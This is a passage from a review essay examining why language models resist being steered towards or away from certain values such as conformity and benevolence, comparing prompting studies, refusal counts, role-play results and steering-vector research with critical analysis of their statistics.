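Models lost the most points on traits such as "Manipulative", "Deceitful" and "Cruel", and often replaced subtle malice with plain aggression. A rival explanation is that models lack the skill, because a convincing manipulator has to pursue a hidden aim while appearing friendly, which is harder to write than kindness. Abstractness is a poor explanation, because one lie is enough to show deceit.

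A later study makes it less likely that lack of skill is the whole explanation. *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026) compared how a character's familiarity, profile structure and moral disposition affect role-play, and found that disposition mattered most. The gap between how well models played moral and immoral characters grew substantially with the alignment training that follows supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers). This alignment training made the words needed to portray immoral characters less likely. Boosting the suppressed traits while the model wrote, without further training, narrowed the gap significantly, so the models could play immoral characters better than they normally did.

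Resistance in role-play is not quite the same as resistance to value instructions. In Yi and colleagues' test, Grok 4 scored 0.56 points lower when playing egoists than when playing flawed but good characters, one of the largest drops. Yet it was among the models that shifted most when Kim and colleagues told them to reject benevolence. The scoring may explain the difference, because a crudely nasty reply would count as strong opposition to benevolence but as a mistake in portraying a charming manipulator.

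### Refusals under value instructions

The plainest form of resistance is refusing to answer. Kim and colleagues counted refusals with the evaluator from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe requests. Refusals were fairly rare when the prompt asked for more of a value, became more common as it asked for less, and peaked when it described a person who strongly rejects the value. Claude 4 Sonnet and gpt-oss refused most often, and Grok 4 was among those that refused least.

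Refusal rates differed most between models for universalism and benevolence. Claude 4 Sonnet's refusal rate for these two values exceeded that of other models by more than 20%, while Phi-4's was among the lowest. Both models still stayed close to their defaults on the two values. Phi-4 must therefore have resisted or diluted the instruction in replies that did not count as refusals, for example by proposing to split the money between the charity and the luxury.

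A simple calculation shows how common refusals would have to be to hide a large change. Suppose that a refusal scores the same as a default reply, that a share r of replies are refusals and that the value falls by F points in all the others. Then

average fall = (1 − r) × F

Refusals alone could reduce a ten-point fall to two points only if the model refused 80% of the time. If it refused 25% of the time, the average would still fall by 7.5 points. So if the average barely moves and the model doesn't refuse most requests, its other replies must also stay close to the default.

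Most models refused less often when the prompt contained statements attributed to the user than when it told the model to be a person who rejects the value. The exceptions were gpt-oss and Phi-4. Some of the resistance may therefore be to playing an objectionable person rather than to the content of the reply. However, the largest changes were smaller with the user statements, so fewer refusals did not mean more steering.

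### Does an initial preference make the opposite value harder to elicit?

If a model's character resists instructions, a stronger initial preference for one value should make it harder to steer the model towards a competing value. *CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 345 high-stakes dilemmas from fields such as medicine, business and journalism. For example, a doctor has to decide who receives a kidney when one of the patients is a close friend.

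They first asked each model whether an action was acceptable without describing anyone's values. They then described a "Character A", who recognises both of the competing values but puts one first, and asked whether this character would accept the action. The answers could be yes, no or ambiguous. For each pair of values, such as safety and self-esteem, they converted the answers into a preference between 0 (always safety) and 1 (always self-esteem). If p₀ is the initial preference, and p_S and p_E are the preferences after steering towards safety and self-esteem, then

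steerability towards safety = (p₀ − p_S) / p₀

steerability towards self-esteem = (p_E − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

Each formula gives the share of the possible change in score that the description produced. Having little room to change cannot by itself make this share low, so the share is a better test of resistance than the raw change in score.

Across ten models and many pairs of values, the more strongly a model initially preferred one value, the less steering tended to move it towards the opposing value. The rank correlation was statistically significant but small (−0.243), so initial preference accounts for only about 6% of the variation in rank. The relationship was much stronger in the Qwen (−0.629) and Llama (−0.547) models, but not significant in the Mistral, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 models.

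The formula is unlikely to explain the correlation, because it tends to produce the opposite pattern. Suppose that steering towards self-esteem always brings a model to 0.9. A model that starts at 0.4 covers 83% of the available room, while a model that starts at 0.2, and so prefers safety more strongly, covers 88%. If initial preferences had no effect on where the models ended up, those that preferred safety more strongly would look easier to steer away from it.

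The task also limits what the result can show about resistance, because the models only had to predict what another person would accept, not recommend it themselves. Lee and colleagues found that models were usually easier to steer with this third-person question than with a first-person version. The default character could therefore have a larger effect when a model answers in the first person.

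### When the user and the developer pull in different directions

In a longer conversation, the user's values also influence the model's replies. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) staged ten-turn conversations between an assistant model and a second model that played the user. The assistant was Qwen3 14B, Llama 3.1 8B or Llama 3.1 70B. They tested two pairs of opposing values: self-direction against security, and universalism against power. They steered the assistant with an instruction or a steering vector, which they either kept fixed or adjusted during the conversation.

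A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, estimated how strongly the conversation expressed each value. By default, all three assistants favoured self-direction over security, and universalism over power. When the assistant's steering and the user pushed in opposite directions, the side that matched the default prevailed in 39 of 48 cases. It made little difference whether that side was the assistant or the user.

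Concreteness does not explain which values prevailed. Security is easier to turn into specific advice than self-direction, and universalism covers a wider range of concerns than power, but the model's default behaviour leaned towards self-direction and universalism, and those two values usually prevailed.

But the 39 cases show less resistance than they seem to. If two equally strong pushes cancel out, the assistant stays at its default, so the favoured value wins even if the model resists neither push. The 48 cases also aren't independent, because they come from the same three models and ten scenarios.

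The conversations in which both sides pushed against the default are more informative. When both sides pushed towards power, Llama 3.1 8B moved that way for the first three or four turns. Under an ordinary instruction, it then drifted back and favoured universalism again by the seventh turn. This suggests a real pull towards the default, but Qwen3 14B did not revert when both sides pushed it towards security.

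The default also shifted without any steering. Qwen3 14B started with a strong preference for self-direction over security, which weakened considerably over ten turns. A default measured from a single reply may therefore be a poor baseline for a long conversation.

Liscio and colleagues did not test conformity or check the probe's readings of these conversations against human judgements. They also trained the probe partly on ValueNet, so any labelling faults in the two main prompting studies may also affect the probe.

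### Do high starting scores leave less to gain?

The most direct evidence on headroom comes from Han and colleagues, who compared each value's score on a values questionnaire without steering to its gain from steering. They extended this analysis beyond their three main models to four others, including Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 32B. Values with higher starting scores tended to gain less, with a correlation of −0.74 for vectors built from replies to value prompts and −0.66 for vectors built from replies that the model wrote without such prompts.

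In one of their dilemmas, Emily leads a software team that is close to a deadline, and one of her staff, Jake, is struggling with problems at home. Without steering, the model already suggested a private conversation, flexible hours and sharing out his work, so steering towards benevolence could add little. The steered model gave firmer advice, telling Emily not to ask for extra hours and also suggesting counselling or time off.

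Han and colleagues conclude that a small gain in some values reflects a high default and not an ineffective vector. This is plausible, but the correlations are weak support for it because the starting score is part of the calculation. If b is the starting score and s the steered score, the analysis correlates b with s − b. When b and s are unrelated and vary equally, that correlation is

−1 / √2 ≈ −0.71

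The reported results nearly match this pattern. A value that scored unusually high by chance before steering would also tend to show a small gain. A better test would estimate the starting score from one half of the questionnaire and calculate the gain from the other half. That would remove the effect of chance errors in individual answers, and any remaining correlation would be better evidence of a real ceiling.

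### Which hard cases does the character explain?

The character explanation works best for attempts to lower benevolence and universalism. These values are defined the same way for every model, so abstractness alone cannot explain why Claude 4 Sonnet and Phi-4 barely changed while Grok 4 and Gemma 3 changed a lot. The refusals and the role-play studies also support the character explanation.

The explanation may also apply to human rights, which models readily supported but were reluctant to reject. A considerate assistant has an obvious reason not to argue against someone's right to a fair trial. Models treated hedonism similarly, but it is less clear why such an assistant would defend pleasure so firmly.

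The model's existing character is only a partly convincing explanation for the conformity results in Kim and colleagues' test. If the model were fairly conformist by default and resisted becoming less so, its conformity score would move only slightly, as they found. But the score fell below zero when the prompt targeted conformity's two parts instead, and real resistance should not disappear so easily. The same change of wording made almost no difference to benevolence, which scored −3.7 when the prompt targeted its parts and −3.3 when it targeted the value directly. How the prompt describes conformity therefore seems to matter more than any commitment the model has to it.

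In Abbo and Belpaeme's dialogues, conformity appeared in 41% of cases under the neutral prompt, which left plenty of room for an increase, but naming it raised the share by only ten points. This small rise stands out even more after allowing for the starting level. Among the other nine values, the correlation between the share of cases showing the value under the neutral prompt and the increase from naming it is about −0.90. Much of this correlation is arithmetic, because all nine values ended between 78% and 93% wherever they started. A straight line fitted to those nine values predicts a rise of about 42 points for conformity.

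Resistance probably doesn't explain that result either, because the uncensored model probably had a weaker trained character than an ordinary chatbot. It might still have favoured independence over deference, but then tradition should also have been hard to elicit, and it rose readily.

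## Do some values need a particular situation, or a concrete description, before they show?

In Abbo and Belpaeme's dialogues, conformity was hard to elicit while tradition was easy, and the model's character does not explain the difference. Perhaps a friendly chat offers few occasions to conform, or the word "conformity" is too vague to guide what a model writes.

### Two replies to the same news

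In the dialogue about Tracy's raise, a reply that expresses achievement is easy to write because her news contains everything the reply needs. One such reply is "You earned it. Go for team leader next."

Conformity is harder to show because it is a matter of restraint. A friend who conforms might hold back from asking how much Tracy now earns and just write "Congratulations, I'm so happy for you", but a friend without that scruple could write the same thing. The restraint is visible only if the reply mentions both the act and the people it would upset, as in "I wouldn't tell the others at work how much you got. Some of them might be hurt." To write that, the model has to invent the hurt colleagues and the temptation to boast.

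The model must also decide whose norms count, because the word "conformity" alone doesn't specify this. If Tracy's colleagues openly compare their salaries, conforming means telling them the amount, which is the opposite advice.

Tradition involves norms too, but following a custom often means doing something. "Take your parents out to dinner, like your family always does" expresses tradition openly, even though the model made up the custom. This difference may explain why tradition rose so much more than conformity.

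The example also suggests a narrower version of the relational explanation, that a value may be hard to express only when the people it concerns are absent. Benevolence needs another person, and Tracy is already in the conversation. But conformity needs someone whose expectations matter, such as a parent, a boss or a group, and a chat between two friends often involves nobody like that.

### Values that appear only in some conversations

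The values a model expresses in real conversations depend strongly on the situation. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), a study by Claude's developer, Anthropic, examined 308,210 Claude conversations from one week in February 2025. The researchers kept only conversations that called for judgement and did not instruct Claude to express any value. Another copy of Claude labelled the values in each conversation, producing 3,307 different labels.

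A few values appeared across most kinds of task. The researchers used the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of a value's frequency across tasks divided by the mean, to measure how evenly each value was spread. Transparency (1.23), helpfulness (1.30) and thoroughness (1.42) were the most evenly spread. These values describe how an assistant does its job, and none is among Schwartz's ten.

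Other values appeared mainly in particular tasks. For each pair of value and task, the researchers calculated

r = (O − E) / √[E(1 − p_v)(1 − p_t)]

where O is how often the two occurred together, E is how often they would do so if they were unrelated, and p_v and p_t are the overall shares of that value and that task. Any r above 4.33 counted as a significant link. The link between historical accuracy and questions about controversial historical events reached 24.55. Claude also expressed "healthy boundaries" unusually often in relationship advice, and "human agency" in discussions of technology ethics. Filial piety, which is close to the "honouring parents and elders" item in Schwartz's conformity, was among the rare labels.

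This is good evidence that models express different values in different situations, but the labels make the effect look larger than it is. "Historical accuracy" has a situation built into its name, so it could hardly appear in relationship advice. Autonomy appeared in several settings, but the situation changed its form and label, for example to "patient autonomy" in healthcare and "team autonomy" at work.

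Rare values also look uneven partly by chance. A value found in 0.04% of these conversations appears in about 123 of them. Even if it had no link to any task, random variation would give it a coefficient of about 0.9 across 100 equally common tasks.

Claude stated its values openly more often when it resisted or reframed what a user wanted than in ordinary supportive conversations, where its values mostly stayed implicit. Conformity may work the same way. If Tracy said she was going to leave work early without telling her boss, a friend could express conformity by objecting.

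### Steering on unrelated questions

If a value needs a suitable situation, instructions that steer a model on that value should work better on related questions. Kim and colleagues tested this by converting their questions and values into lists of numbers that represent meaning, then treating the closest pairs of question and value as relevant and the most distant as irrelevant. Without steering, models leaned for or against a value on relevant questions and stayed near neutral on irrelevant ones. Steering changed the scores by similar amounts on both kinds of question.

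This counts against the situational explanation, at least as a general rule. Models can apparently find a reason that fits a value even when the question has little to do with that value. For example, someone told to value conformity could justify donating to charity by saying that people expect it, even though nothing in the question suggests that they do.

The result counts less against the idea that conformity depends on the situation, because the comparison averages many values and could hide one that depends on it heavily. Even the irrelevant questions usually asked for an opinion or a choice, which a model can give reasons for, whereas a reply to Tracy's news needs neither.

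Steering can also move a value by similar amounts on relevant and irrelevant questions even when the value had less room to rise on the relevant ones. Suppose a value starts at 5 out of 10 on relevant questions and at 0 on irrelevant ones, and steering adds 2.5 points to both. The value has covered half the remaining distance to the top of the scale on the relevant questions, but only a quarter on the irrelevant ones. It also ends at 7.5 on the relevant questions and 2.5 on the irrelevant ones, so a reader would still see much more of it in answers to the relevant questions.

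### Steering a value through its parts

A more concrete description can make a large difference, at least for lowering conformity. Kim and colleagues compared prompts that targeted a value directly with prompts that targeted two related values, which for conformity were its two halves. The table gives the average scores on the scale from −10 to 10.

| Value | Steered through | Reject: direct | Reject: through parts | Support: direct | Support: through parts |
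|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | Rules, interpersonal conformity | 4.7 | −1.7 | 7.1 | 7.5 |
| Benevolence | Caring, dependability | −3.3 | −3.7 | 6.5 | 6.7 |
| Face | Power, security | 5.1 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Humility | Conformity, benevolence | 2.5 | 4.0 | 6.7 | 5.9 |

Steering through the parts widened the range for conformity from 2.4 points to 9.2, close to the 9.8 points that direct steering achieved for benevolence. Nearly all of the extra range came from prompts against conformity. Prompts in favour of it raised the score by only 0.4 points, though the score may have had little room left to rise.

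The benevolence score barely moved even though it could have fallen much further, so it is unlikely that two instructions simply have a stronger effect than one.

The direct prompts quoted a value's definition and left out its name, so the ambiguity of the word "conformity" can't explain the difference either. The definition may be the problem. The benevolence prompt used Schwartz's wording, and the conformity prompt probably did too. If so, a model told to reject conformity had to reject restraint from acts that violate norms, which is close to a triple negative and much harder to follow than an instruction to reject rules. Qwen3's confused answer to the charity question suggests that models do have trouble with this kind of instruction.

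The rows for face and humility are a poor test of concrete wording because the prompts steered each value through two separate, neighbouring values. They used power and security to reach a middling level of face, and conformity and benevolence to do the same for humility. This made face slightly easier to lower but humility harder to move in either direction, which gives no reason to expect a general benefit from replacing one value with two others. The benefit for conformity seems to depend on parts that name something a person can plainly do or refuse to do.

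This only partly explains Abbo and Belpaeme's result, because their model had trouble adding conformity, while the clear improvement here was in removing it. The two tasks may differ because breaking a rule is visible in a reply, but following one often is not.

### Rules about behaviour and rules about traits

Research on constitutional AI has also tested concrete wording. In this method, developers write a list of principles, a model uses them to choose one reply from each pair, and further training favours the chosen replies. A principle can describe a trait ("Choose the response that is most reliable") or a behaviour ("Choose the response that avoids giving advice").

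In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a small Llama model apply 185 principles to 1,800 conversations and checked how often its choice matched the reply people had preferred. Trait principles had slightly lower odds of a match than behaviour principles (odds ratio 0.95), a difference of just over one percentage point at the average match rate of 57.8%. Positive wording had a larger effect (odds ratio 1.27), a difference of nearly six points.

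But matching human preferences is not the same as expressing a principle. Kyrychenko and colleagues came closer to measuring expression when they trained a model on 58 principles from Anthropic's constitution. For each principle, a judge compared the trained model's replies with the original model's. The trained model won most often on non-aggression (63% of comparisons), which the researchers had classed as a trait. Its five worst principles, with win rates between 23% and 31%, were all about behaviour.

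So behavioural wording did not reliably make a principle easier to follow. But whether a principle is classed as behavioural is a weak guide to how concrete it is. For example, one of the five behaviour principles at the bottom is about putting humanity first, which leaves much of what a model should do unspecified.

Eight of the ten best-followed principles described what the model should avoid. This doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that restraint is hard to express, because the test made restraint unusually easy to see. The users' messages came from a dataset about avoiding harmful replies, so many of them probably invited the model to do what the principles forbid. The judge also compared two replies side by side, which makes restraint easier to notice when only one of them shows it. Abbo and Belpaeme's detector was given one reply at a time, usually to a message that didn't invite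 the model to do anything it should avoid.

A very general principle can also work. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) tested whether the single principle "do what's best for humanity" could produce a fairly harmless assistant. According to Kyrychenko and colleagues' summary, training on a few general principles of this kind did produce one, while specific principles gave finer control over behaviour. Abstract wording is therefore less of an obstacle to making a model broadly good than to making it show one particular value.

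### Choosing an action instead of inventing one

If conformity is difficult because the model has to invent a suitable action, it should stop being difficult once the model only has to choose among actions already written. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit. For each request, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 wrote one action for each of Schwartz's ten values. The researchers turned these into 15,000 four-option questions, with each option representing a different value.

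They then asked four models to pick the option that best reflected a named value. The models chose correctly 88.7% of the time on average, where guessing would give 25%. Accuracy was lowest for benevolence and achievement, at about 83.5%, even though achievement had responded best in the dialogues. Conformity was not among the weak values in this test.

This fits the idea that models understand conformity well enough but lack occasions to express it, and it weakens the claim that conformity is too abstract for them. The requests for advice helped because the people making them were about to act, and because the researchers had removed posts too simple to allow several plausible actions.

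Recognising an action may also be easier than it looks, since the options can contain obvious clues. In one request, a mother objects that her former partner is introducing their three-year-old to his new girlfriend without consulting her. One option is to remind him of the "family traditions and values" they agreed to uphold. A model could match that option to the value of tradition without understanding much about it.

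Asking the models to answer as a person who holds the value made them slightly less accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 3.9 points on average and 6.6 points on achievement. A persona therefore doesn't automatically make a value more concrete, since a persona described only as holding a named value adds no detail beyond the name.

### Stated values and chosen actions

A model can also endorse a value in general and then choose an action that conflicts with it. Psychologists call this a value–action gap in people. Huang, Qin and colleagues compared the priorities that ten models reported on a values questionnaire with the values behind their choices in the Reddit scenarios, this time without telling them which value to follow. The correlation was 0.32, compared with 0.41 for 47 people who did both tasks. Both figures are imprecise because each is based on only ten values, but a questionnaire is still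 a poor guide to what a model will recommend.

The gap between the values a model states and the actions it chooses depends on the situation as well as the value. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) tested 56 of Schwartz's more specific values in 132 settings, combining 12 countries with 11 topics such as work, religion and health. Each model first rated its agreement with a value in that setting, then chose between an action that supported the value and one that opposed it. The two answers conflicted in 14% to 19% of cases, depending on the model.

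For GPT-4o-mini, several of the largest gaps between words and actions involved independence, choosing one's own goals and moderation. The gap for choosing one's own goals was the largest of all 56 in the Philippines but small in the United States. Independence and choosing one's own goals belong to self-direction, which rose more than any other value when Abbo and Belpaeme named it. A large gap is therefore a different problem from a weak response to instruction.

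Some of these gaps also come from how extreme the actions are. In a scenario about religion in the United States, one model agreed with loyalty but chose to criticise members of its religious group in public. In the option's wording, the alternative was "unwavering support for them in every instance", which a loyal person could reasonably refuse to give.

Two bachelor's theses from Delft University of Technology tested whether giving a model a persona closes the gap between its stated values and its actions. *Exploring the value-action gap* (Lakerveld, 2026) gave models including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 personas built from answers to cultural questions, such as how important religion is. The personas generally narrowed the gap, but not for politeness, one of the four items in Schwartz's conformity. *Evaluating the Value-Action Gap in Small Language Models using Moral Foundations Theory* (Lekkerkerker,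 2026) tried 64 moral profiles on three models with one to three billion parameters. Loyalty and social order kept almost the same place in the ranking of gaps, but so did daring, which is not a relational value.

The gap between what a model endorses and how it acts can stay the same size even when a persona works, because the persona might make the model both endorse politeness more and act more politely. These results therefore don't show that personas fail to change social values. To find out whether a persona changed how politely the model acts, one would need to look at the actions separately.

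### Some values show less in people too

Human behaviour also reflects some values better than others. In *Values and Behavior*, Bardi and Schwartz (2003) examined how closely people's values relate to common behaviours that express them. The table compares their three groups of values with the share of headroom closed for each value in Abbo and Belpaeme's dialogues.

| Link with behaviour in people | Values, with headroom closed in the dialogues |
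|---|---|
| Strong | Stimulation (44%), tradition (61%) |
| Moderate | Power (63%), universalism (64%), hedonism (71%), self-direction (75%) |
| Marginal | Conformity (17%), benevolence (48%), security (74%), achievement (84%) |

Conformity ranks low in both people and the model, and tradition does much better than conformity in both. The two rankings otherwise have little in common. Achievement is only marginally linked to behaviour in people but responded best in the model, while stimulation is strongly linked to behaviour in people but came second from last in the model. The rank correlation is about −0.2, so the values that show weakly in human behaviour are not generally the ones that are hard to elicit from a model.

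Conformity is only weakly linked to behaviour in people, and Bardi and Schwartz suggest that pressure from social norms may be the reason. Nearly everyone is polite to their boss, including people who care little about conformity, so an observer can learn little from politeness about who holds the value. Lee, Bardi and colleagues, in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, propose that the link between a value and behaviour is stronger in people who consider that value important.

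A chatbot trained to be considerate may be like the polite employee. In the dialogues, a neutral reply already raised conformity more than the instruction did. If the model is considerate anyway, an instruction to conform will change its reply mainly when something tempts it not to conform, for example when Tracy wants to skip a dull family dinner and asks her friend for an excuse. Researchers could add such a temptation to half of Abbo and Belpaeme's dialogues. If naming conformity still added only ten points in those dialogues, a lack of occasions to conform would no longer be a good explanation for the small increase.

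## Are abstract traits harder to steer from inside the model?

When a prompt names conformity, the model has to interpret the word. A steering vector avoids that step because researchers build it from example texts and add it directly to the model's activations. If conformity is hard to elicit with prompts only because its name is vague, a vector should work well, but if abstractness itself is the obstacle, abstract traits should be hard to elicit with vectors too.

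### Why stronger steering eventually fails

Suppose a model's activations consist of only two numbers (each layer of Qwen2.5 7B has 3,584). Two thrifty replies produce the activations (5, 2) and (7, 4), and two replies without thrift produce (2, 3) and (4, 1). The averages are (6, 3) and (3, 2), so the steering vector is their difference, (3, 1).

As the model writes a new reply, its activations before the next word are (3, 3). Adding the vector with a strength α of 0.1 gives (3.3, 3.1), which is almost unchanged. With α = 1 the result is (6, 4), close to the thrifty replies. With α = 10 it is (33, 13), which resembles neither group. The later layers never received activations like these in training, so the text stops making sense.

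Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, sorted steered replies by outcome. An under-steered reply answers the question but lacks the intended concept, a successful one does both, and an over-steered one no longer answers sensibly. If the concept is emojis, for example, an over-steered reply may be nothing but emojis. As α grows, the under-steered share U falls and the over-steered share O rises, so the share of successes

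S(α) = 1 − U(α) − O(α)

first rises and then falls. A vector works only if the concept appears before the text breaks down. Some concepts have a wide range of useful strengths, while for others the model goes almost directly from no effect to nonsense.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found a similar curve for the traits themselves. Beyond a moderate steering strength, most traits became weaker. Coherence and relevance fell steadily as the strength increased, and garbled text cannot express a trait well.

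### Surface features succeeded least

Fan and colleagues tested the effect of abstraction directly, using 50 concepts at each of three levels. Low-level concepts concern the surface of the text, such as emojis, capital letters or a numbered list. Mid-level concepts concern how the reply proceeds, such as asking a clarifying question or keeping a formal tone. High-level concepts include personas, such as a teacher or a lawyer.

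For each concept, they generated 50 texts that show it and 50 that do not. They built one vector from the difference between the two sets' averages and another from a classifier trained to tell the sets apart. They then steered three small models on 50 general instructions, using 45 strengths for the first kind of vector and 18 for the second, which produced 1.4 million replies. They excluded cases where the model already showed the concept without steering, so a success cannot be due to the model's default behaviour. A language model classified the replies, and its labels agreed well with those of human annotators (kappa 0.83).

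| Model | Vector from | Low-level | Mid-level | High-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | Difference of averages | 10% | 24% | 23% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Classifier | 7% | 13% | 13% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Difference of averages | 12% | 30% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Classifier | 15% | 30% | 27% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Difference of averages | 9% | 21% | 20% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Classifier | 10% | 25% | 22% |

The success rates are low because they appear to average over all strengths, including those that don't work. On Qwen3 1.7B, 10% of 45 strengths is four or five, and 24% is about eleven. The table therefore mostly measures how wide the range of working strengths is. A concept that works perfectly at only two strengths would score badly.

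The low-level column has the lowest rates in every row, but it should have the highest if abstract concepts were harder to steer. High-level concepts did only slightly worse than mid-level ones.

Concrete concepts may be hard to steer for reasons other than their concreteness. A steering vector pushes the same way at every word, so it suits properties that run through the whole reply, such as formality, much better than properties that depend on counting or position. Several low-level concepts depend on one of these, such as starting with the words "Let me" or using exactly three bullet points. Fan and colleagues included the bullet points even though they seemed impossible to steer. This explanation fits emojis and capital letters less well, because a reply can use them throughout.

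The high-level group is also less abstract than its name suggests. Thirteen of its 50 concepts only require the reply to mention something, such as music, cooking or a particular country, and one word can be enough. None of the 150 concepts is a Schwartz value. The closest to conformity is probably a mid-level concept, the use of polite markers such as "please" and "thank you". It covers visible politeness but leaves out the restraint that seems to make conformity hard to show.

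### Dispositions were easier than identities

Bas and Novak compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviours in five categories, which they ordered from surface style to whole identities. They steered Llama 3.1 8B at one middle layer, and GPT-4.1 scored how strongly each reply showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100. The table gives the average scores with steering for four of the categories, next to the same model's scores with an ordinary role prompt.

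| Category | Abstraction, as Bas and Novak rate it | Steered | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona types, such as a pirate or a vegan | Low to medium | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Personality traits (the Big Five) | Medium to high | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | High | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | Highest complexity | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Results in the fifth category, style, varied widely. Double spacing responded well to steering, but capital letters often scored lower than with a prompt.

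The vectors worked much better for personality traits than for pirate personas, even though the traits are more abstract. They worked worst for public figures. Bas and Novak's explanation for this is more convincing than the abstractness rule, though the result fits both. A vector can shift a tendency that the model already has, such as being anxious or outgoing, but it cannot supply facts. To sound like Marie Curie, a model needs to bring up her life and work, and a prompt with her name achieves this far better than adding a constant vector to the activations.

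On this account, values should be fairly easy to steer, since a value is closer to a tendency than to a body of facts. Tradition may be a partial exception because recommending that someone follow a custom requires facts about the custom.

The personality scores need caution, however. In their section on steering strength, Bas and Novak report that persona types and style cues reached the highest peaks, while personality traits peaked lower and faded earlier. That is hard to reconcile with an average of 90.8 for personality and 67.1 for persona types. Both could be true only if persona types peaked above personality traits and then fell a long way, but personality traits reportedly faded earlier.

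Steered replies were also less relevant and coherent than prompted ones, which the trait scores do not measure. Averaged over all behaviours, steering scored 44.0 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence, while the two prompted models scored 78.6 and 82.4 for relevance and about 88 for coherence. A reply can show a trait strongly and still ignore the question. Fan and colleagues would count many such replies as over-steered, so the two tests measure success differently. Both still provide evidence against a simple rule that abstract traits are harder to steer.

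### What does predict success?

In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for properties of the example texts that predict whether a steering vector will work. The experiments used Llama 2 7B and 36 sets of two-option questions about a model's conduct and personality. Steering shifted the answers as intended on average, but moved about a third of them the wrong way. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

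Each pair of example answers has its own difference in activations, dᵢ = hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻, and the steering vector v is the average of these differences. Braun measured how well the individual differences agree with it:

agreement = average of cos(dᵢ, v)

The cosine is 1 if two directions coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. Behaviours with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer answers that moved the wrong way.

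Low agreement is a problem because differences that point in many directions largely cancel out in the average. If the differences all have the same length, agreement is the length of v divided by that length. For Braun's most steerable behaviours, the individual differences were about twice as long as v, which corresponds to an agreement of about 0.5. For the least steerable ones, they were more than four times as long, which corresponds to an agreement of less than 0.25.

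A more precise version of the abstractness hypothesis, based on agreement, is that a value is hard to steer if its examples have little in common inside the model. Following a dive operator's rules, obeying a parent and holding back a tactless question might all be examples of conformity, but they may well change the activations in different ways. Universalism is at least as varied, though, and it responded well when Abbo and Belpaeme's prompt named it. Researchers can calculate agreement before they steer anything, so the steering results cannot influence the measurement.

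How well a behaviour can be steered seems to depend less on the wording of the training prompts than on the behaviour itself. Braun built vectors from seven kinds of training prompt, which varied in whether they included instructions, worked examples and a filled-in answer. Vectors for the same behaviour often pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. But no kind of prompt was clearly best, and a behaviour hard to steer with one kind was usually hard to steer with the others.

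#### Separation between the two sets of examples

Bas and Novak found no link across their 50 behaviours between how well a steering vector worked and how far the texts that show a trait were from those that do not (r = −0.045), although it seems natural that greater distance would help.

Braun found that separation does predict steering success when measured relative to spread. Suppose the two sets of texts for a behaviour have averages 10 units apart along the steering direction. If individual texts typically lie 2 units from their set's average, the sets are clearly distinct, but if they typically lie 20 units away, the sets overlap heavily. Braun's most steerable behaviours looked like the first case and the least steerable like the second.

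The difference between raw and relative separation doesn't fully explain the disagreement. In Braun's most steerable behaviours, the individual activation differences were larger and pointed in more similar directions, so the raw distance was larger too. Bas and Novak describe their measure in two ways, as a difference in activations and as a difference in the trait scores of the example texts, so their null result is weak evidence about the geometry of the activations.

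#### Linear accessibility

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) reports the strongest correlations. A language model's last step turns the activations of its final layer into a probability for every possible next word. Billa also applied this step to earlier layers and measured how often the most probable word was the right answer. This share, called the concept's linear accessibility, shows whether the concept is already in a form that the model can turn directly into words.

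Billa built 25 sets of simple prompts, each with two possible answers, and compared the highest accessibility at any layer with the largest effect of steering for 24 of them. The rank correlation between the two was 0.86 to 0.91 on five models. Continents, for example, had an accessibility of about 0.7, and steering raised the probability of the target answer by 77 percentage points on Llama 3.1 8B. Concepts related to odd and even numbers mostly scored below 0.05, and steering had little effect on them.

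The measure works because steering adds a direction to the activations, and the model's last step turns that direction into higher probabilities for some words and lower probabilities for others. If the direction doesn't point towards suitable words, steering has no useful effect. Steering can fail even when the activations contain the concept. A trained classifier could recognise Billa's concepts with more than 93% accuracy at every layer, including early layers where steering did nothing.

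Part of the correlation comes from concepts with no accessibility, which also show no steering effect. Among concepts with an accessibility above 0.1, the correlation was only about 0.5 on two smaller models, but between 0.84 and 0.93 on three others. The correlation also depended on very uniform prompts. When Billa compared concepts that differed in format and number of possible answers, it was only 0.18, which could be due to chance.

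Schwartz's values differ in many more ways than that, and they have no single correct next word, so the current measure doesn't work for conformity. Billa suggests using a set of suitable words instead. Achievement would probably do well on such a test, because words like "success" and "goal" fit it and sound natural in a reply. It's harder to think of such words for conformity, which can mean holding back a remark.

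Fan and colleagues could also predict the outcome of steering after the model had written only a few words. Their classifier compared the activations with and without the vector and sorted replies into the three outcomes reasonably well, even for concepts absent from its training data (macro-F1 of about 0.7). The direction the activations moved was more informative than the distance, which fits Braun's results on agreement.

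None of these predictors measures abstractness. An abstract trait can have consistent examples and an obvious vocabulary, and a concrete one can lack both.

### Two kinds of value vector

Han and colleagues built vectors for Schwartz's ten values, including conformity. They collected 26,334 questions that real users had asked chatbots and had models answer them with and without an instruction to hold a particular value. GPT-4o-mini then sorted the replies by whether they expressed the value. Each value got a prompted vector and an unprompted one, which reflects how the model expresses the value without being instructed to.

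The prompted and unprompted vectors for a value partly overlap, and the shared part seems to contain most of the value's meaning. Han and colleagues plotted the shared directions for all ten values on two axes, and the directions formed groups consistent with Schwartz's circle. The unprompted vector had almost no effect on questionnaire answers once they removed what it shared with the prompted vector, but the prompted vector kept about half of its effect after the equivalent removal.

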